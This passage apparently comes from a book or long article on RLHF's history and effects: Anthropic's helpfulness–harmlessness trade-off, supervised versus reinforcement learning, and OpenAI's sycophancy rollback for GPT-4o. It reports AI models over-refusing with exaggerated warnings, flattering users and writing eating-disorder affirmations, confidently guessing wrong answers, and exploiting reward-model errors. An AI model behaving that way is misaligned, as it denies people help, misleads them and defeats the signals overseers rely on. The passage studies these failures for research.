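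Labelers chatted with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, they saw two replies and chose one to continue the conversation. Anthropic collected no human demonstrations. Its first model had instead learned to behave as if its prompt always contained example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The researchers largely let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They checked how well labelers wrote rather than how often they agreed, because they thought people who have interesting conversations also have good judgment. Labelers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in the summarization project. Labelers were not expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

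The reward model shared this weakness. In one test, the question was how US presidential elections work. The better reply was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was a fluent explanation that wrongly gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the second reply. People had written both replies, so they differed from the model-written replies it was trained on.

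### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected two datasets. For helpfulness, labelers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply, and training then treated the other reply as the better one.

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
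|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when, for example, a user asks for help robbing a bank. A reward model trained mainly on data for one goal did much worse than chance on data for the other. Reward models trained on both could learn when each goal applied, and larger ones did this better.

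The policies still did not balance helpfulness and harmlessness well. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness just by recognizing dangerous requests and writing something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

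Their method of collecting data made this worse. Labelers always continued with the more harmful reply, so the conversations grew more harmful with each turn, and the data contained few examples of a very good response to a dangerous request. The researchers wanted a model that could explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have labelers choose the best reply instead.

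Ouyang and colleagues had avoided this conflict by putting helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training data and leaving refusals for later. ChatGPT did learn to refuse. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that it had picked this up "automatically" from human preferences, while Leike listed refusals among the behaviors OpenAI wanted. Anthropic changed its approach at the end of the year with *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used human judgments only for helpfulness and relied on AI feedback for harmlessness.

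### New feedback every week

Bai and colleagues also tested how far they could trust the reward model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization.

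Before that point, progress followed a simple pattern. The gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

reward gain ∝ √KL

The researchers suggested an explanation. Let δ be a small change in the policy. The starting model was not at a maximum of the reward, so the reward rises in proportion to δ. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when δ is zero, so it grows in proportion to δ². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and doubling the gain takes four times as much divergence. If this explanation is right, most of the training made only small changes to the original model.

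Reward models become unreliable at high scores because their training data contains few replies that good. To address this, Anthropic had labelers talk to its best RLHF models and compare their replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. It did this about once a week for five weeks. Since RLHF makes a model's replies less varied, Anthropic had labelers talk to several versions at once.

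The comparisons became harder as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted labelers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the initial model, but only 67% for those from the RLHF models. To check that the new data was better and not just more plentiful, the researchers trained two policies on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000 each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the initial model, while the second's were drawn equally from all three stages. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that collecting feedback on newer models' replies helps.

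Anthropic found little of the alignment tax seen with InstructGPT. RLHF made its small models worse at standard language tests, but it improved the scores of the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, when the prompt contained no solved examples, and left them about the same when it did. TriviaQA was an exception. Labelers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warned that this might not reflect performance on real tasks.

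OpenAI has described a similar loop for ChatGPT after its release. Agarwal told Heaven that when people found ways around ChatGPT's refusals, the company added them to its training and testing data. OpenAI also had one chatbot attack another and trained ChatGPT on the successful attacks.

### The Kenyan workers and the toxicity filter

OpenAI relied on both ChatGPT's own refusals of harmful requests and separate software that warned about or blocked unsafe content. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that workers in Kenya had labeled text for a toxicity detector that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

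Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company. Many described violence or sexual abuse, including the abuse of children, in graphic detail. About three dozen workers, divided into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labeled the passages so that a classifier could learn to recognize such text. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to the classifier and to efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

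The Kenyan workers sorted passages into categories, and their labels served to filter text. In RLHF, by contrast, people compare a chatbot's replies to show the model which answers they prefer. TIME blurred this distinction in a later profile of one of the workers, Richard Mathenge, which described the work as training ChatGPT not to repeat toxic material.

According to Perrigo, the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax.

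All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The workers said counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful, whereas Sama said therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

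Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said this was because OpenAI had asked for some illegal images in a separate project, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had also mentioned bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs.

### Did research on RLHF make AI safer?

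Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI because he was worried about the risks of advanced AI. Two months after ChatGPT's release, some people with the same worry thought the method had mainly helped companies sell AI and speed up its development. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people cannot always tell what an action will lead to. But proposed improvements, such as debate between models, also depend on learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical and so had little interest in its deeper problems. He thought researchers who built it could observe its failures instead of only predicting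 them.

Christiano also responded to the objection that RLHF speeds up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable. He argued that training on demonstrations works nearly as well and that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He added that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made the eventual change more abrupt. To the objection that RLHF hides a model's problems by making its behavior look good, he replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise use cruder fixes. He agreed that the case for his work would be much weaker if the whole approach could never succeed, but he did not think anyone had shown that it couldn't.

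In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed most strongly about the commercial effect. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

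Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was itself much better than GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because ordinary users could talk to it directly, it was easy to try, and it showed people progress they had missed. In his view, supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Their estimates were closer when they expressed them in time. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, AI as capable as people would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both are rough personal estimates of the whole release's effect, so RLHF's share would be smaller.

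Habryka also doubted that others would have developed RLHF so soon. He said that no lab focused on making AI more capable had done so independently. He didn't count Anthropic, because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had used RLHF for GopherCite and Sparrow, but its work isn't good evidence that RLHF would have spread without the original group. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and was an author of both papers.

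Statements by ChatGPT's developers partly support both sides. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use, which fits Christiano's explanation. Fedus credited the conversational data with a large improvement, but this data included both demonstrations and comparisons. Schulman's view that one round of imitation would not have been enough favors Habryka, though he also thought that repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning could have come close. OpenAI has not published a comparison that settles the question.

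In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a broader objection that does not depend on how ChatGPT succeeded. He argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies, though it might also escape control. On this view, well-meant alignment work can still speed up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The argument against this work that he found most convincing was that researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on methods that were useful at a smaller scale. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with fairly small versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times as large.

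## The GPT-3.5 models: what reinforcement learning added to supervised fine-tuning

Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about whether supervised fine-tuning alone could have produced something like ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests this, but two GPT-3.5 models it sold in 2022 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with PPO.

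### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI described its training methods in a "model index for researchers", which it later took down.

| Model | Base model | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations and on model answers with a top rating |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | The same method as text-davinci-001 |
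| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model trained on comparisons |

For text-davinci-002, labelers rated model answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained only on those rated 7. The model had therefore already learned from human judgments as well as from human writing. This supervised method discards every answer rated below 7, so it treats a 6 the same as a 1. PPO also trains on bad answers, making low-scoring ones less likely, and it can use a reward model to score any number of new answers.

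The two models probably differed in more than their training method. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so even models trained with the same method could have different data. Any advantage of text-davinci-003 could come partly from newer or better examples.

Schulman told Patel about an instruction-following model that was trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT. This must be text-davinci-003. He thought that with a chat interface it would have been fairly close to ChatGPT. It was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and recognizing its own limitations. OpenAI had used PPO for both models, so PPO alone can't explain the difference.

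The InstructGPT experiments allow a closer comparison, because the models shared the same base and demonstrations. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. The corresponding figure for reinforcement learning in WebGPT was 58%. The InstructGPT comparison is still inexact, because the supervised model had made 16 passes through the demonstrations, while Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a model that had made only two, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

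### How the two models answered opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models, including both GPT-3.5 models, with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and recorded the probability that a model gave each option. For each question, they calculated

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

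where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total amount of probability that has to move to make the two distributions equal, counting each move by the number of steps it covers on the answer scale.

Suppose 30% of people strongly approve of a president, 30% somewhat approve, 20% somewhat disapprove and 20% strongly disapprove. If a model puts all its probability on "strongly approve", W is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.3, and the alignment is 0.57. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.93. A model therefore scores lower for ignoring disagreement, even if it picks a popular answer.

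| Alignment with | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative Americans | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal Americans | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The PPO model matched the views of all three groups less closely than text-davinci-002 did, and the drop was largest for very conservative people. It often put nearly all its probability on one view. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. Prompting the models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

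This looks like an effect of reinforcement learning, but supervised training on top-rated answers can evidently narrow a model's opinions too. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 without PPO, and it fell about as far below GPT-3 as text-davinci-003 fell below text-davinci-002.

### Training on answers the model doesn't know

Schulman made a more specific argument for reinforcement learning in a talk at Berkeley on April 19, 2023. Berkeley News covered the talk in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a network of facts learned from its original training data. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use those facts.

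His example was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. A labeler writes the correct answer, "Solo". If the model already has information about the film, the demonstration teaches it to answer questions using the information it has. If it doesn't, the demonstration teaches it to make up a plausible title. A labeler who writes "I don't know" can teach the model to withhold information it does have. Labelers can't avoid either mistake, because they can't see what information the model has.

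Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, as in Alpaca. The small model would learn to answer as confidently as the large one even though it stores less knowledge.

Goldberg (2023), who had doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary, developed the argument further in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He argued that demonstrations only show a learner what is right. A teacher who omits some examples can leave the learner with a false idea, but a learner who tries out answers can find out that they are wrong. Goldberg found this more convincing than the common argument that supervised training unfairly penalizes a good answer worded differently from the demonstration, which did not persuade him because supervised training works well in practice.

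He limited Schulman's argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. The argument does not apply to summarizing a text in the prompt, where the text supplies the facts, or to writing a story, where the model is supposed to make things up.

Some readers objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so the model could learn the new fact. Goldberg had considered this possibility and argued that memorizing one film's title does no harm, but developers want the model to generalize to other questions, and it may learn to make up titles when it answers them.

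Later evidence supports part of his answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on mixtures of facts it could already recall and new facts. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early prevented much of this loss of accuracy.

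### A price for wrong answers

With reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answer and receives a reward. The table shows two possible ways to set the reward.

| Response | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Without a penalty, guessing earns p on average, which is never less than the zero for "I don't know". With the penalty, it earns

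p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

so guessing pays only if p is above 0.75. A model that is 90% sure of "Solo" expects 0.6 points and should answer. If it is only 30% sure, it expects −1.8 and should admit that it doesn't know. The labeler no longer has to guess what the model knows, because the reward favors answering only when the model is likely to be right.

This works only if the model can tell how sure it is and sometimes says "I don't know" during training. Schulman thought models could judge their own certainty fairly well, at least for simple questions. To get the model to say "I don't know", both he and Goldberg suggested starting with supervised examples of a model admitting ignorance. Reinforcement learning could then teach it when to do so.

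The reward model in RLHF does not set such a clear penalty for mistakes. It learns from comparisons, which show which answer people prefer but not how bad a mistake is. For example, suppose labelers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 73% of the time because they often miss the mistake. The preference formula from the summarization work turns these rates into rewards of about 2.9 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. Guessing would then earn more reward on average than "I don't know" whenever the model is more than about 25% sure.

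Schulman acknowledged that long answers usually mix true and false statements, and that a program may contain a single error in 100 lines. He also noted that labelers may lack the information to check a claim, so the reward reflects "what's convincing, what sounds right". He saw retrieval and citations, which WebGPT used, as another part of the solution.

### Did supervised training make InstructGPT hallucinate more?

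One of Goldberg's readers pointed out that the InstructGPT results seemed to contradict Schulman's argument. On customers' tasks that called only for information from the prompt, labelers found less invented material in the supervised models' answers than in those of the PPO models. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT put the rates at 7.8% for the supervised models, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 41.4% for GPT-3. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT.)

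Another reader replied that these results combine models of different sizes, and that the supervised model did better only at the largest size and by a small margin. That claim is hard to reconcile with a combined gap of more than nine percentage points. The supervised models do seem to have made up less information on these tasks.

But the tasks included ones like summarizing an article, where the model didn't need to know the facts in advance, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks from the argument. TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, is closer to what Schulman had in mind. The table shows automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with the ordinary question-and-answer prompt.

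| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| PPO with original training text mixed in | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Supervised training did not make the model less truthful here either. About half of the supervised model's true answers were uninformative, while nearly all of the PPO models' true answers were informative. The automatic scores exaggerated the gains, so the real difference is probably smaller. The results suggest that reinforcement learning helped on general knowledge, but they don't confirm Schulman's explanation, which predicts that a supervised model will guess too much. This one often gave uninformative answers instead.

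### A thousand examples

Schulman thought that several rounds of supervised training on model outputs that people had edited could come close to ChatGPT. This would avoid much of the knowledge problem because the model writes most of the text. He told Patel that this process "looks a bit more like RL", since people respond to what the model currently does.

*LIMA* (2023) took supervised fine-tuning further. It fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. The paper concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in its original training and needs only a little more training to learn the style of an assistant.

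The comparison with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two systems had different base models. The 65% figure also includes ties. The researchers noted that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write and are hard to produce at scale. LIMA was also less robust than commercial models. It usually answered well, but an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak response.

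Reliability matters a great deal in a product that answers millions of questions. A thousand examples can show a model what good answers look like without doing much to stop it from giving bad ones. Training on comparisons is better at preventing bad answers because it includes the answers people rejected.

### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these rejected answers without PPO. In the reward model's loss, it replaces the two scores with the rewards implied by the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which gives

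loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

where y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred and y₂ is the other one. Everything in this loss is a probability that the policy or the starting model can calculate. Training can therefore reduce it directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, by making y₁ more likely relative to y₂.

At the start, the policy and the starting model are the same, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and people choose y₁ over y₂ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The loss is then lowest when the odds of y₁ against y₂ have risen by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. The KL-penalized optimum in the earlier example changed the odds by the same factor, raising the probability of the preferred answer from 0.10 to 0.45.

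The DPO researchers tested the method on the Reddit summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for models with openly available weights.

DPO shows that some of the benefits people attribute to reinforcement learning come from the comparisons. Its usual form has the disadvantage of training on a fixed set of answers, while PPO keeps generating new ones and can correct mistakes that appear only after the policy has changed. Developers can make DPO more like the repeated rounds used for ChatGPT by collecting new comparisons between rounds of training.

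### Exams, calibration and variety

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. This fits OpenAI's view that such training mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

Calibration changed much more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. On a subset of a large multiple-choice test, the average calibration error rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from PPO.

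The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows how a reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and these match how often each is right. If the reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher and β is 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.95, though it is still right only 70% of the time. Rewarding the best answer does not train the model to match its probabilities to how often its answers are right.

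The same pressure can reduce variety. If people slightly prefer one kind of story, a policy that maximizes reward will write that kind much more often. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) tested this with 4,374 prompts meant to evoke different imaginary authors. It compared davinci-instruct-beta with text-davinci-003 and a later conversational model, and found that the newer models were less able to write from different perspectives. The base models also differed, so RLHF may not be the only cause.

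Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by applying different methods to the same base models. RLHF worked better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs but produced much less varied outputs.

Supervised training can have a similar effect. Users had noticed that text-davinci-002 kept returning to a few favorite answers, which they called mode collapse and blamed on RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this after it emerged that OpenAI had probably trained the model another way. In the InstructGPT tests with pairs of sentences about people such as the mechanic, the largest supervised model also favored one sentence over the other more strongly than the PPO model did, with an average entropy of 0.50 bits, compared with 0.62 for PPO and 0.74 for GPT-3. Training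 on the same demonstrations sixteen times may have made its probabilities too extreme.

### When reinforcement learning works better

More recent studies suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the task. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

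The game suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check every answer, so a model can try different calculations and learn which ones work. A model trained to copy solutions may instead learn that a king is always 10. Supervised training was still useful at the beginning because the model had to write answers in a format the checker could read.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general explanation of why reinforcement learning helps, since in principle a developer could get the same policy from comparisons with or without a separate reward model. They found the most support for the idea that it helps when judging an answer is easier than producing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule and guide the policy toward answers that satisfy it. When they reduced the task to writing two-word summaries, which made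 producing an answer not much harder than judging it, reinforcement learning's advantage disappeared.

Imitation can teach a model the general manner of an assistant, which would explain LIMA's good results. Reinforcement learning helps more on long or difficult tasks where people or computers can recognize success. Its advantage depends on the reward, so a reward that doesn't penalize factual errors won't teach a model to avoid them.

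### Why models still guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model's original training leads it to make some false statements, even if all the training text is true. Many facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, their analysis predicts that a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

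Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But Kalai and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under this scoring, shown in the "no penalty" column of the earlier table, a model should always guess.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

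| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the average scores would be −0.56 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and −2.01 for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used above. They want developers to change the main benchmarks this way, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if all the others reward guessing. The rule is easiest to apply to short questions with one correct answer. For a long reply, a grader would first have to decide which statements are wrong, the difficulty Schulman described in 2023.

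## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training too hard on human approval

A model that is rewarded too much for pleasing people can learn to flatter them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was too quick to agree with users and praise them, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by adapting a response to the quirks of the people judging it instead of improving it.

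OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, 2025, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on May 2.

### How users' ratings entered the reward

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each combined many small post-training changes that the company had first tested separately. In reinforcement learning, the reward combined several signals, such as whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory from earlier conversations, and added more recent data.

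Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a small change in weighting could reverse which reply gets the higher reward. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the reward, the candid reply leads by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.10. Training magnifies such gaps. If the two replies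 start out equally likely, the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.05 gives the candid reply a probability of 73% in the first case and 12% in the second.

Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

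The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. The test questions covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the April update's results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do.

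Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. The users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and usage patterns. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should do well by these measures whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI also admitted in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may like hearing that a business plan is brilliant and only learn months later that the plan was bad.

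### Ratings by users and by labelers

A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a single response, usually about something that matters to them personally, without instructions on what to look for. After a quarrel with a friend, for example, a user may well prefer a reply that takes their side. WebGPT's labelers had no personal stake in the questions. They compared two answers using written criteria and could see the quotes cited for each claim.

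Researchers can also check whether labelers are consistent. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their labelers' standards might gradually change, so in most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same supervised model. The rate at which labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant. Thumbs ratings, by contrast, come from whichever users choose to click, so a change in the ratings could reflect a change in the model, in the users or in what they ask.

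Users know some things that labelers have to guess, such as what they meant by a request and whether the code they received works. OpenAI said the thumbs signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is probably weaker evidence that a response was good, since it can also mean the response was pleasant to read.

Flattery can sway labelers too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Anthropic's labelers were more like ordinary users than WebGPT's were, because they judged replies to their own messages and largely decided for themselves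 what "helpful" meant.

### How a search for high scores finds errors

A reward model learns any bias in the judgments it trains on and adds errors of its own. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries they had deliberately made worse. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about 25% of the time, but in another test it scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once in about 42% of cases.

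Such errors do little harm while few of the policy's summaries contain them. But optimization makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their high scores. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

They describe a simple case in which a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated random error. If both follow normal distributions, an answer that scores s points above average is on average better by

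s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. The other point is luck. Quality still rises with the score here, so random error alone makes optimization less effective but does not make it harmful.

Quality falls only if the reward model's score becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar text. For example, if longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, a more extreme form of the wordiness OpenAI reported when it launched ChatGPT.

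### The summaries got better, then worse

Stiennon and colleagues looked for the point at which further optimization makes summaries worse. They used PPO to train several policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Lowering the penalty's coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 raised a policy's KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.0.

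At first, labelers liked the summaries more as the KL divergence grew. Then their preference declined, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, summaries with higher reward model scores tended to be the ones people liked less. One policy had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two main policies.

The problem also occurs with measures that aren't learned. The researchers used best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 2,048, to select summaries by ROUGE, the older measure that counts shared words. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model. A better measure evidently allows more optimization before quality declines.

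### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Measuring this curve precisely would take a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

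They expressed the result in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. If the starting policy's average gold score is 0, the scores after optimization are approximately

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. a determines how quickly the gold score rises at the start, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

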